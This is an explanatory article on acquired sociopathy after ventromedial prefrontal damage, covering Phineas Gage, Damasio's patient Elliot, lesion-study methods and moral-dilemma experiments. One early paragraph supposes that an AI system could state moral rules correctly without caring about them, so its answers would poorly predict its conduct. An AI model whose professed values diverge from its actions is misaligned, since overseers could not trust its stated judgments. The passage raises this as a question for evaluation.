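# Acquired sociopathy: what ventromedial prefrontal damage shows about knowing without caring

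## What is acquired sociopathy?

Acquired sociopathy is a lasting decline in a person's social conduct and personal decisions after brain damage. The person led a normal life before the damage, and their intellect remains largely intact. The damage usually involves the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes.

The syndrome is puzzling because patients' conduct does not match their judgment. Someone with it may hear a story about a man tempted to break a promise, say correctly what he should do, explain the answer well, and then break their own promises with no sign of distress. *Impaired social response reversal* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) reports that the best-documented patient, whom researchers call EVR, showed intact social knowledge on tests that included a standard interview about moral dilemmas. Yet after his operation he divorced twice and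 went bankrupt through business ventures whose failure was predictable.

Only some patients with acquired sociopathy commit crimes, although the word "sociopathy" suggests crime. In *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019) found 85 cases in the medical literature up to April 2018. The misconduct ranged from lost jobs, squandered money and tactless remarks to theft, sexual offences and murder. They called the number of well-documented cases surprisingly small, given how long doctors have reported them and how popular the syndrome has become among scholars and in the press.

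Philosophers cite the patients when they debate whether someone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have at least some motivation to do it. Writers on artificial intelligence cite them because an AI system without feelings might similarly be able to state moral rules correctly without caring about them. If people need feelings to act on what they know is right, such a system's correct answers would be poor evidence of how it would act.

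### The region and the causes of damage

The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. "Ventral" means toward the underside, and "medial" means toward the midline between the brain's two halves, so the vmPFC lies low and near the middle, roughly behind the space between the eyes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a review of patient research by Schneider and Koenigs, defines it as the lower half of the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex together with the inner part of the orbital surface, the underside that rests above the eye sockets. On Brodmann's numbered map of the cortex, it includes areas 11, 12 and 25 and parts of 10 and 32. Researchers don't agree on its borders. Older papers abbreviate it as VMPC or VM, and many of them count the whole orbitofrontal cortex as part of it.

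The uncinate fasciculus, a hook-shaped bundle of nerve fibres, connects this region to the front of the temporal lobe and to the amygdala, a structure deep in that lobe that takes part in emotional reactions. This connection fits the usual account that the vmPFC links knowledge of a situation with emotional value.

Most patients in the research literature have damage from one of four causes. The first is surgery for a tumour, often a meningioma, which grows from the membranes around the brain. Removing one from the floor of the skull can leave damage on both sides of the brain that is stable after recovery, though a slow-growing tumour gives the brain time to compensate. The second is a ruptured aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) on the anterior communicating artery, which joins the vessels supplying the two frontal lobes. This damage tends to lie further back and is often on one side.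 The third is a stroke in the anterior cerebral artery, which also usually harms only one side. The fourth is head injury, which seldom damages only one area. *Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior* (Berretta, Manni and Soligo, 2026) describes how mechanical force stretches and breaks nerve fibres across the brain, including the uncinate fasciculus, and so disconnects regions that the blow may have spared.

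### Two names, neither of them a diagnosis

Physicians had written about changes of this kind since the nineteenth century, most famously in the railway foreman Phineas Gage. In 1975, Dietrich Blumer and Frank Benson described several patients who had become apathetic, irritable, disinhibited and brash after damage to the lower prefrontal cortex. Standard tests found little or no intellectual loss that could explain the patients' poor decisions. Blumer and Benson gave the condition its first modern label, "pseudopsychopathy", because it resembled psychopathy in its shallow emotion, callousness and irresponsibility. Clinicians came to pair the term with "pseudodepressed", for frontal patients whose main problem is inertia, but most patients have a mixture of the two, according to HealthyPlace's *psychopathology of frontal lobe syndromes*.

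The term "acquired sociopathy" dates from 1985, when Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published their study of EVR, the man Damasio's later book calls Elliot. EVR had lost tissue on both sides of the vmPFC at 35, when surgeons removed a meningioma. His changed behaviour had remained stable for eight years, and people took him for a malingerer because his measured intelligence was superior. Eslinger and Damasio contrasted him with developmental psychopaths, who "never learn socially acceptable patterns of behavior". EVR had learned such patterns and lived by them for most of his life, so his sociopathy was called "acquired". "Sociopathy" also had a clinical sense. According to Blair and Cipolotti, Damasio meant the label for people who, after orbitofrontal damage, met the criteria for "sociopathic disorder" in the 1980 edition of the American psychiatric manual, which included lack of remorse,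 defective planning and recklessness about other people's safety.

Neither name is a formal diagnosis. A psychiatrist using the current manual, DSM-5, would record "personality change due to another medical condition". Mindsplain's *Personality Disorders DSM 5* (2019) gives a frontal lobe lesion as the example of such a condition. The criteria, which PsychDB reprints, require a persistent change from the person's earlier personality and evidence that a medical condition directly caused it. They also require significant distress or impairment, so a patient who is impaired but not distressed still qualifies.

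A person who was normal until a brain injury in middle age cannot be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder, though that label sounds closer. Its criteria, as BPDFamily reprints them, require evidence of conduct disorder, a pattern of serious misbehaviour in youth, before the age of 15. After a head injury, Blair and Cipolotti's patient JS, an electrical engineer, assaulted hospital staff, expressed no regret and pushed a patient about in a wheelchair while she screamed in terror. His conduct closely matched the adult part of the criteria, but he had been a quiet man with no psychiatric history.

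The older label survives as "organic pseudopsychopathic personality", a term that coders file under F07.0 in the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, according to CISMeF's *Personality change due to known physiological condition*. The American edition in force since October 2025 also keeps the term in the entry *F07.0*. It is listed as a synonym for a broader category, alongside "lobotomy syndrome" and "frontal lobe syndrome".

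### What a lesion study can show

Many claims about the vmPFC and conduct rest on lesion comparison studies, which examine people with areas of damaged brain tissue. Researchers give the same task to people with damage in the region of interest, people with damage elsewhere and healthy people. If only the first group does badly, brain injury in general cannot explain the failure, and the researchers infer that the region is necessary for normal performance. Scans of healthy people cannot support that inference on their own, because a region may be active during a task that does not depend on it. Eslinger and Damasio compared EVR with patients who had damage higher on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, or on the upper outer surface (the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex), and found that these patients did not have his impairments.

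In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a later study, researchers asked 20 patients with vmPFC damage, 9 with dorsolateral damage and 23 healthy volunteers to interpret nonverbal expressions of emotion. Only the vmPFC patients did worse than the healthy volunteers. This suggests that their social knowledge may not be wholly intact, since a person may be able to state a rule about hurting people and still fail to see that someone is hurt. But with only nine patients in the dorsolateral group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate impairment in that group.

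Twenty patients is a large sample in this field. Schneider and Koenigs reproduce lesion maps from eight studies, whose vmPFC groups have between five and ten patients each. Researchers can get larger samples by recruiting people with damage anywhere in the brain and then testing, point by point, which damage goes with which deficit. In one such study of 344 patients, poor performance on a gambling task was linked most strongly to damage in the vmPFC, and poor performance on tests of planning and control to damage in the dorsolateral and anterior cingulate regions.

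Lesions also don't follow the boundaries between the brain regions researchers want to study, and damage to neighbouring regions can change a result. In one study, vmPFC patients reported less regret than other people when a gamble they had turned down would have paid better, but in another they reported normal regret. Schneider and Koenigs suggest that damage to the neighbouring lateral orbitofrontal cortex may explain the difference. In the first study, the patients' damage extended into that region. In the second, the vmPFC patients had no damage there, and a separate group who did felt less regret. The cause of the damage may also matter. One comparison of patients with strokes and several kinds of tumour found no difference between them on four standard tests of reasoning and control, but other studies did find differences.

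The same patients also appear in multiple papers. Blair and Cipolotti cite seven publications on EVR alone, so a reader who counts papers will overestimate how many patients were studied. Even the careful survey by de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues lists a woman with the patient number 1164 twice, under two different papers, though the entries apparently describe the same person.

Their survey also complicates the link between the vmPFC and acquired sociopathy. Of the 85 cases, 37 had damage in only one hemisphere. Elsewhere in the literature, they found reports of antisocial change after damage to the anterior temporal lobes, hypothalamus and brainstem, and of people who did not become sociopathic despite extensive prefrontal damage on both sides. These reports imply that decent conduct depends on more than the vmPFC, and that losing much of the prefrontal cortex does not affect everyone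 in the same way. The survey cannot show how often vmPFC damage leads to sociopathy, because de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues selected cases by behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to start from everyone with the damage and count how many changed.

### Developmental psychopathy

Both labels invite comparison with developmental psychopathy, a personality disorder present from youth and marked by callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and antisocial conduct. Researchers usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case records and scores twenty items from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40. The customary threshold in North American research is 30. The items fall into two broad groups. Factor 1 covers personality, including superficial charm, grandiosity, shallow emotion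 and lack of remorse, and Factor 2 covers an impulsive, irresponsible and antisocial way of life.

De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues defined sociopathy for their survey as a chronic disregard for the rights of others that broadly overlaps with Factor 2 but need not include Factor 1. A patient can therefore meet the definition without the charm or cold manipulation that people associate with a psychopath. A few patients come closer to full psychopathy. One man, injured at 14, later killed a woman and scored 26.3 on the checklist. Many earlier writers used "sociopathy" and "psychopathy" interchangeably, which makes old case reports hard to classify.

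### Four senses of "caring"

These patients are commonly described as knowing what is right but not caring. "Care" can mean at least four things here, and the evidence differs for each.

Caring can mean feeling an emotion, such as guilt at having let someone down. Researchers learn about felt emotion mostly by asking patients, and the answers conflict. Patients in one study reported sharp drops in negative feeling, while patients in another reported normal feelings when researchers induced moods in the laboratory. Anger and irritability often increase, so it is wrong to describe these patients as generally lacking emotion.

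Caring can also mean a bodily response. The usual measure is the skin conductance response, a brief change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. Damasio and colleagues found weak responses when patients simply looked at emotionally charged pictures. Blair and Cipolotti point out that the patients showed appropriate responses when asked to describe the same pictures. Such bodily signals are central to the somatic marker hypothesis, Damasio's proposal that emotional signals learned from past outcomes guide choice.

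A motive inclines a person toward an act, whether or not the person feels anything, and a stronger motive can outweigh it. One man in the 2019 survey, who had a tumour in the right orbitofrontal region, knew that his sexual conduct was inappropriate but said that "the pleasure principle overrode" his restraint. If his account is accurate, he had some motive to hold back.

Caring in its last sense is a pattern of action, such as keeping appointments, paying debts and sparing other people's feelings. The patients fall short most plainly in this sense, and outsiders can observe it. Patients with vmPFC damage also share less money with anonymous partners in laboratory games. But conduct alone does not show what a person feels or wants. A disorganised man who forgets his daughter's birthday may have wanted all along to remember it and be distressed afterwards.

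The patients remain conscious and articulate, and they can talk about themselves and their history, but their self-awareness has gaps. Schneider and Koenigs list lack of insight among the changes that reliably follow damage on both sides, and some patients confabulate, producing false memories without intending to deceive. In one experiment, patients talking to a stranger used inappropriate nicknames and disclosed highly private matters. People who misjudge themselves in this way may also misreport what they feel, so their statements about caring need checking against their bodily responses and behaviour.

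## What happened to Phineas Gage and to Damasio's patient Elliot?

Popular accounts of acquired sociopathy usually pair two men. Phineas Gage was a railway foreman in Vermont who survived an iron bar passing through his head in 1848. More than a century later, Damasio presented Elliot, called EVR in medical papers, to general readers as a modern Phineas Gage. The evidence about Elliot is much better, because Damasio and his colleagues tested him for years, while most of the information about Gage's character comes from one country doctor.

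### The accident and Harlow's two reports

On 13 September 1848 Gage, who was 25, was packing gunpowder into a hole in the rock near Cavendish, Vermont, with a tamping iron, a smooth, pointed rod 1.1 metres long that weighed 6 kilograms. His gang was clearing the way for a railway line. He looked round at his men and dropped the iron, which struck a spark and lit the powder. The explosion drove the rod up through his left cheek, behind the eye and out through the top of his head.

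Gage was speaking within minutes. He rode to his lodgings sitting up in an ox cart and climbed the stairs with John Harlow, a 29-year-old doctor, holding his arm. Gage told Harlow that he hoped he "was not much hurt". Infection then nearly killed him. Two weeks after the accident, his friends had a coffin ready, and an attendant begged Harlow to let him die. Harlow instead opened an abscess on Gage's forehead and drained eight ounces of pus. By mid-November Gage was walking about town, and later that month he went home to New Hampshire.

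Harlow's first report, in 1848, dealt with the wound and its treatment. He wrote that he would keep Gage's "mental manifestations" for a later paper, which took him twenty years. By then Gage was dead, and his family had let Harlow have the skull. *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, a talk Harlow gave to the Massachusetts Medical Society in June 1868, describes how Gage seemed in April 1849, seven months after the accident. His employers, who had thought him their most capable foreman, refused to take him back, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". He swore grossly, which he had not done before, and showed little respect for other people. He resented advice that conflicted with his wishes and kept making plans that he soon dropped for others.

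Nearly every later portrait of Gage draws on that passage, but the talk also includes more favorable details. Gage's mother told Harlow that he entertained his small nephews and nieces with invented stories about his adventures. He became very fond of children, horses and dogs. He worked in a New Hampshire livery stable for about a year and a half, then left for Chile, where he looked after horses and drove coaches.

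For the twenty years between Harlow's two reports, until 1868, American physicians widely believed that Gage was mentally intact, according to *Phineas among the phrenologists* (Barker, 1995). Henry Bigelow, a professor of surgery at Harvard, observed Gage in Boston for eight or nine weeks and declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". The inscription on the tamping iron, reproduced in the University of Akron's *The Phineas Gage story*, also describes him as fully recovered. Barker traces the disagreement between Harlow and Bigelow to their education. Harlow was interested in phrenology, the doctrine that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain and that the shape of the skull reveals the organ's size, so a change of character after a brain injury made sense to him. Bigelow had learned that damage to the brain's hemispheres did not affect the intellect, and he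 gave the change little weight. According to Barker, critics of phrenology used Gage as evidence against it.

### What later writers added

Damasio, in *Descartes' Error* (1994), praises Harlow's account as trustworthy and sparing in its interpretation, but adds a good deal to it. He writes that Gage took jobs on horse farms after losing his post as foreman, and tended to quit "in a capricious fit" or lose them through poor discipline. As support, he quotes Harlow's remark that Gage was always finding something that did not suit him, but Harlow was describing the last months of Gage's life, after his seizures had begun. Damasio also makes Gage a circus attraction, while Harlow wrote only that he spent some time with his iron at Barnum's, then a museum in New York. Damasio guesses that a visitor to San Francisco in 1860 would have found Gage "drinking and brawling" in a rough part of town.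 According to Harlow, Gage arrived there ill, got better, was anxious to work and took a job on a farm.

Other writers went further, some describing Gage mistreating his wife and children, though he had neither, and others making him a drunk, a beggar or a psychopath. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan compared these accounts with the original sources and found that nearly all of them exaggerate the change in Gage well beyond what people who had met him described. Zbigniew Kotowicz, another critic of the legend, observed that Harlow "does not report a single act that Gage should have been ashamed of", which seems right apart from the swearing.

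Harlow made mistakes too. He dated Gage's death to May 1861, and Damasio repeats the error. Macmillan's account for the University of Akron corrects the date using the funeral director's and cemetery's records, which put the burial on 23 May 1860.

### Which parts of the brain did the iron destroy?

Nobody examined Gage's brain after his death. While dressing the wound, Harlow had pushed one finger down through the top of the head and another up through the cheek. He believed that the right half of the brain was uninjured. In 1868 he wrote that the iron must have disabled the front lobe and part of the middle lobe on the left, leaving the right side to function alone.

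In 1994 Hanna Damasio and colleagues used a computer to try to determine which parts of Gage's brain the iron rod had damaged. They estimated the shape of his brain from photographs and measurements of his skull, then passed a virtual rod through a model brain along the paths that the damage to the bone allowed. They concluded that the rod had injured both frontal lobes, the left more than the right, damaging their undersides and inner surfaces but sparing their outer surfaces. On this reconstruction, Gage lost part of the vmPFC on both sides, as Elliot did.

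Two later groups studied CT scans of Gage's own skull and rejected that conclusion. Hanna Damasio's team had adjusted a digital model of another person's skull to Gage's measurements, and critics complained that some of the team's assumptions about the exit wound contradicted Harlow's observations. In 2004, Ratiu and colleagues noticed that the hole in the base of Gage's skull is only about half as wide as the iron. They inferred that the skull hinged open as the iron went through and that the soft tissues then pulled it shut. Like Harlow, they concluded that only the left frontal lobe was damaged.

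Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, agreed with them about the side. They also estimated the damage to the white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions, and judged that this damage did at least as much to change Gage as the loss of cortex. Another reconstruction, *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*, laid the path of the injury over an atlas of connections made from scans of 129 healthy adults. The damaged tracts extended to areas far from the wound and linked regions involved in emotion and decision-making.

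The dispute matters because writers often treat Gage as the first case of vmPFC damage changing a person's conduct. If the iron damaged only the left side of his brain, he is an unusual example. In a survey of 85 published cases by de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues, whose tables do not include Gage, 34 of the men had damage on both sides, 25 only on the right and 8 only on the left. If severed connections caused much of the harm, we cannot tell from Gage's behaviour what the vmPFC contributes on its own.

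### The coach driver in Chile

Macmillan also argues that Gage got better. Gage left New England in August 1852 with a man who was starting a coach line at Valparaíso, and he stayed in Chile for about seven years. An American doctor who knew him there in 1858 and 1859 reported that he was still driving coaches and had "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties".

The work was demanding. Harlow wrote that Gage often drove a heavily laden coach with six horses. According to Macmillan, the route between Valparaíso and Santiago meant a thirteen-hour day over a hundred miles of poor road. Gage had to get up early, harness the horses, leave on time, collect the fares and get on with his passengers, all in a country whose language was new to him. Macmillan thinks the erratic Gage of 1849 could not have kept such a job. He suggests that its fixed routine helped Gage relearn the skills he had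 lost, and compares it to the training that the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria devised for Soviet soldiers with frontal injuries.

Macmillan's argument is persuasive but indirect, because it relies heavily on what coach drivers in general had to do. The doctor's remark was about mental faculties, and a doctor might have said the same of Elliot, who had a superior intellect even though his life was in ruins. But Macmillan's case is strengthened by how long Gage supported himself. He did so in only two jobs from early 1851 until shortly before his death, whereas Elliot could not keep any job for long.

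One case in the survey gives Macmillan's idea some support. A man whose brain was injured on both sides at 21 was hyperactive but showed no other abnormal social behaviour for several years. He began stealing after his wife left him and he fell under bad influences. He robbed a petrol station without covering his face, and stole caviar in view of the cameras at the supermarket where he worked. One case proves little, but his circumstances seem to have mattered as well as his injury.

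Gage is a poor example of a man who knew what was right and did not care. Harlow recorded no questions put to him about right and wrong, so we can't tell what he still knew. Harlow found Gage's memory good, but called him "a child in his intellectual capacity" and judged his faculties "decidedly impaired, but not totally lost". Damasio concedes that no evidence shows whether Gage's values had changed or had merely stopped influencing his decisions. Based on patients he studied himself, Damasio thinks that people with such damage keep some of their values in the abstract but cannot connect them to real situations. Gage's attachment to children and animals and his eagerness to work suggest that he still cared about some things.

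### Elliot's life before and after the tumour

We can safely infer that Elliot is EVR. Their medical histories and later misfortunes match, and Paul Eslinger, Damasio's co-author on the 1985 paper, appears in the book as one of the people who tested Elliot.

Before his illness, Elliot was a senior accountant at a home-building firm. He was a good husband and father, and his younger siblings and colleagues looked up to him. Then he developed severe headaches and trouble concentrating, and other people had to finish or correct his work. A tumour the size of a small orange, in the midline above his nasal cavities, was pushing both frontal lobes upward. Surgeons removed it, along with the brain tissue it had damaged.

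Eslinger and Damasio had reported damage to the vmPFC alone. In the book, Damasio says the damage stayed within that region on the left, but on the right it also destroyed the white matter at the core of the frontal lobe, so much of the cortex there no longer worked. Even the standard case of vmPFC damage therefore involved damage outside the vmPFC.

After the operation, Elliot needed prompting to get up and go to work, and he could not manage his time once there. He fully understood the client documents he had to sort, but he might stop to read one closely for the rest of the day, or spend an afternoon considering whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. His employer eventually dismissed him, and so did later ones. Outside work, according to de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues, he could take hours to decide where to eat dinner.

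Elliot started collecting junk and went into one business after another, from home-building to managing investments. He ignored his friends' warnings about a disreputable partner, put all his savings into their venture and lost everything. His wife divorced him. He then briefly married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and that marriage also ended in divorce. By the time Damasio met him, he was living in the care of a sibling, and the authorities were refusing him disability payments because several professionals had found nothing wrong with his mind. Damasio's opinion that his problems had a neurological cause got the payments restored.

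### Normal scores and missing feelings

Damasio expected Elliot to fail the tests that people with frontal damage usually fail, but Elliot passed them. He scored average or better on every part of a standard intelligence test. On two memory tests with a distracting task in between, he was 100 and 95 per cent correct. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test requires a person to sort cards by colour, shape or number and notice when the examiner changes the rule. Patients with prefrontal damage tend to stick with the old rule, but Elliot completed all six categories in 70 sorts. He could also make sensible estimates from incomplete knowledge, as a person must when guessing how many giraffes live in New York City. He answered questions about ethical dilemmas and financial problems much as the laboratory staff would have.

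Elliot even produced a normal profile on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long self-report questionnaire, though his family could have immediately described a drastic change in his personality. Damasio blamed the tests, which did not measure the abilities Elliot had lost.

Damasio realised only after a break from the problem that he had paid too little attention to Elliot's emotions. Elliot told the story of his ruin calmly, like an uninvolved spectator, and Damasio felt that he was more pained by it than Elliot was. In many hours of conversation, he never saw Elliot sad, impatient or frustrated. Elliot was much the same outside the clinic. He seldom got angry, and when he did, it passed quickly.

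Damasio's colleague Daniel Tranel had been showing Elliot disturbing pictures, including collapsing buildings, burning houses, and people hurt in accidents or about to drown. After one session, Elliot offered his own explanation. He told Damasio that subjects that had stirred strong emotion in him before his illness no longer caused any reaction, good or bad. Damasio summed up his condition as "to know but not to feel".

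Elliot made the remark spontaneously and could compare himself with the man he had been, so he had kept some insight into his condition. But the remark is one man's recollection of how he used to feel, reported by a doctor who was looking for a link between emotion and decision. It also concerns caring only in the sense of felt emotion. Elliot still had motives, since he could become absorbed in a document for a whole day. Damasio went on to use gambling games and measurements of sweating to study a further question, whether the missing feelings caused Elliot's bad decisions.

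Almost all of Elliot's failures were in running his own life. Damasio does not describe him attacking, robbing or threatening anybody. He was pleasant, tactful and quietly funny, and unlike Gage he never used profanity. His family suffered badly when he lost his career and savings, but Damasio describes no sign that he intended or enjoyed their suffering.

### How typical was Elliot?

Other patients in the survey had similar histories. After a stroke, a minister and counsellor could no longer hold a job or manage everyday life. A dependable worker and husband became irresponsible, went bankrupt and divorced. A decorated soldier, wounded in Vietnam, gave away so much money to people in the street that his probation officer took over his finances. He had also been arrested for shoplifting.

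Other patients were far crueller. Franz Binz, a good-natured furrier who fell from a high window, became mean and deceitful and enjoyed frightening and tormenting his fellow hospital patients. About twenty of the 48 patients with damage on both sides, including Elliot, have case summaries that mention no crime, violence or sexual misconduct. But many of those summaries are very short, and several share the same stock wording, so a summary without a crime may just lack detail. The published cases probably also overrepresent dramatic ones, since a doctor is more likely to write up a murder than a series of lost jobs.

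Elliot fits the survey's pattern in his sex and the side of his damage. Of the 85 patients, 67 were men. Elliot's damage was on both sides but worse on the right. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues conclude that men are especially likely to develop the syndrome after damage to the right hemisphere or both hemispheres, while most of the affected women had damage on both sides. Only four women in the survey had one-sided damage, too few to conclude much about such cases.

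Researchers who started with the injury and then asked what had changed provide a better guide to the usual pattern. Joseph Barrash and colleagues did this in 2000 with the Iowa Rating Scales of Personality Change. Someone who knows the patient well rates 30 characteristics for how disturbed each is now and how much it has changed since before the damage. The scales therefore don't rely on patients' descriptions of themselves, which had made Elliot look normal on the Minnesota questionnaire. The researchers compared 7 people with vmPFC damage on both sides, 14 with other prefrontal damage and 36 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex.

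All seven in the first group had developed the same broad syndrome. Their emotions were duller, yet they controlled their emotional reactions poorly. They made bad decisions, especially in social matters, had trouble pursuing goals and showed a striking lack of insight. They were more often apathetic, indecisive, irritable, socially inappropriate and poor at planning than the 36 patients whose damage lay outside the prefrontal cortex. They also differed in several characteristics from the patients with other prefrontal damage, which suggests that the location of the injury mattered. But the group was small, and the relatives had to recall the patients' earlier personalities while already knowing about the injury.

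Elliot matches this description in his flat feelings, his indecision and his inability to plan or finish things, but not in his temperament. The seven patients tended to be irritable and easily frustrated, whereas Elliot sat through hours of repetitive questions without showing impatience.

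## Do the patients still know right from wrong?

Patients with acquired sociopathy mostly answer as other people do when a researcher describes a situation and asks what someone should do or what will probably happen next. The two main exceptions are that they are unusually willing, at least in hypothetical cases, to kill or injure one person to save several others, and that they judge failed attempts at harm leniently. They also do badly on some tests that use pictures instead of words, a weakness that may matter more in daily life.

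### Five tests of EVR's social knowledge

The case of EVR, the man Damasio calls Elliot, is puzzling largely because he seemed to still know how people ought to behave. He gave ordinary answers to Damasio's first questions about ethics and money. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then gave him five formal tasks. Saver and Damasio published the results in 1991 as *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient with acquired sociopathy*, and Damasio later described the tasks in *A Modern Phineas Gage*, a chapter of *Descartes' Error*.

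Saver first tested EVR on four awkward social situations. In one, somebody has broken their spouse's flower pot, and EVR had to think of ways to keep the spouse from getting angry while the examiner kept asking what else the person could do. He produced as many relevant ideas as the comparison group, with and without prompting. The next four stories involved temptation, such as a bank teller handing over too much money. EVR described what the main character would think and what would happen, and the examiners counted how often he mentioned the consequences of a choice. He did better than the comparison group.

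In the third task, EVR had to explain how each of ten stories reached its happy ending, such as how a newcomer to a neighbourhood ended up with many good friends. His score was the number of effective steps in his answers, and Damasio found no impairment. In the fourth task, EVR saw thirty cartoons of people in social situations and had to pick the most likely sequel to each from three further panels. He picked correctly about as often as normal people did.

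The last task was an interview based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that moral reasoning develops in stages. The interviewer presents a conflict between two moral demands, such as whether a man should steal a drug to keep his wife from dying, and the person must give an answer and defend it in detail. At the two lowest stages, people argue from punishment or from what they would gain in exchange. At the third and fourth, they appeal to getting on with others and keeping society in order, and at the fifth, to individual rights and the social contract. EVR scored 4/5, between the fourth and fifth stages. According to the studies Damasio cites, 89 per cent of middle-class American men are still at the third or fourth stage at 36, so EVR did at least as well as most. Because the stages classify a person's reasons, his high score means that he could build a good moral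 argument, which is a different skill from keeping a promise.

Damasio's overall conclusion is only that the damage had not destroyed EVR's social knowledge "as retrieved under the conditions of the experiment". In the experiment, EVR was discussing invented people, and he could not lose money or a friend over his answers. The study also had only one patient.

Later writers often leave these limits out. Greene and Haidt (2002) say that such patients in general keep their abstract social knowledge. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, cite two publications for the claim that the patients keep their intelligence, their logic and their knowledge of moral norms. One is the study of EVR, and the other argues for more lifelike tests of planning and control. The claim may well be true, but this literature relies heavily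 on the results of one man, EVR.

### Killing one person to save several

Most of Saver's tasks had answers that sensible people would agree on. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, used cases where people disagree to test whether emotion helps produce moral judgments or merely follows them. If it helps produce them, people who have lost much of their social emotion should judge differently in cases that normally arouse strong feeling.

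The study tested six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides, two from surgery for meningiomas and four from burst aneurysms. All six had weak skin conductance responses to emotionally charged pictures. A clinician who did not know the study's hypotheses rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as moderately or mildly impaired. The study compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve patients whose brain damage had spared the regions that researchers consider important for emotion.

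Everyone read 50 short scenarios, each ending in a question like "Would you … in order to …?" Eighteen had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas, in which the participant would harm someone directly, for example by pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar. A separate group of healthy people rated the personal actions as much more emotional than the impersonal ones (5.9 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

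Answering yes always meant going ahead with the act. Researchers call a yes in these dilemmas "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, though a person can say yes without holding that theory. They call a refusal "deontological" when the person refuses because they think such harm is forbidden.

The patients answered the non-moral and impersonal scenarios much as the two comparison groups did, but they said yes to the personal dilemmas more often than either group. The whole difference came from 13 of the 21 personal dilemmas, which the researchers called "high-conflict". The comparison groups had almost unanimously said no to the other eight, the "low-conflict" dilemmas, and the patients also said no to every one of those.

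In a low-conflict dilemma, a parent could abandon a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. The rule against harming children settles the matter because there is no comparably important reason to abandon the baby. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* gives a version of a high-conflict dilemma in which enemy soldiers will find and kill you and some of your townspeople unless you smother a crying baby. The rule against harming the baby still applies, but so does the principle that it is better to save more lives. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that most people's horror at smothering a baby helps them decide between the two. The patients still know both rules but don't feel that horror, so they have little to weigh against the number of lives saved.

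If this explanation is right, the patients should have no trouble with the low-conflict dilemmas, where a rule is enough to decide, and they had none. Healthy people had found the two kinds of dilemma about equally emotional, so if people refused only because of strong feeling, the patients should also have accepted some of the low-conflict acts.

The patients' odds of saying yes to a high-conflict dilemma were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged patients. If healthy people said yes half the time, odds 4.7 times as high would mean the patients said yes about 82 per cent of the time. With only six patients, the estimates are rough, and the comparison with healthy people only just reached statistical significance. The result is more convincing because the patients said yes more often than both other groups in all 13 dilemmas.

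Other teams have found the same tendency. Thomas and colleagues (2011) included dilemmas in which a person could save a group of strangers by indirectly harming a relative. Patients with vmPFC damage again accepted the harm more often than healthy people or patients with other brain damage did.

Frontotemporal dementia, which gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, can change people's answers even in easy cases. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, includes a study of 13 people with the form of the disease that mainly alters behaviour. They gave more utilitarian answers than healthy people in low-conflict personal dilemmas, and these answers were associated with grey matter loss in the vmPFC. But the disease spreads well beyond that region, so it may also have damaged whatever allowed Koenigs's patients to reject the utilitarian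 option in such dilemmas.

None of this shows what the patients would do on the bridge. *The role of social cognition in decision making* calls the dilemma studies "off-line" because nobody in them makes a real decision or lives with the result. It also says the participants judged what people ought to do, which isn't quite right for the 2007 study. That study asked "Would you", so participants had to predict their own behavior, and a person might think an act right but doubt that they could go through with it. In Scientific American's *Emotional Morality*, Koenigs warned against concluding that people without social emotions are dangerous.

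### Why do they say yes more often?

The usual explanation is that the patients have lost an aversion to causing harm. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Moretto and colleagues, who measured skin conductance while people considered the dilemmas. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with stronger responses were less inclined to endorse harm, and that vmPFC patients did not produce such responses before endorsing it. The patients also decide faster than healthy people, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies. One would expect faster answers if the patients had less resistance to overcome.

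Damage elsewhere in the brain can have the opposite effect on patients' answers. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. These patients accepted the utilitarian option less often than the comparison group, and their skin responses were stronger than normal. Arousal and refusal therefore rise and fall together in two very different groups of patients, though arousal could be a result of finding an act unacceptable as well as a cause.

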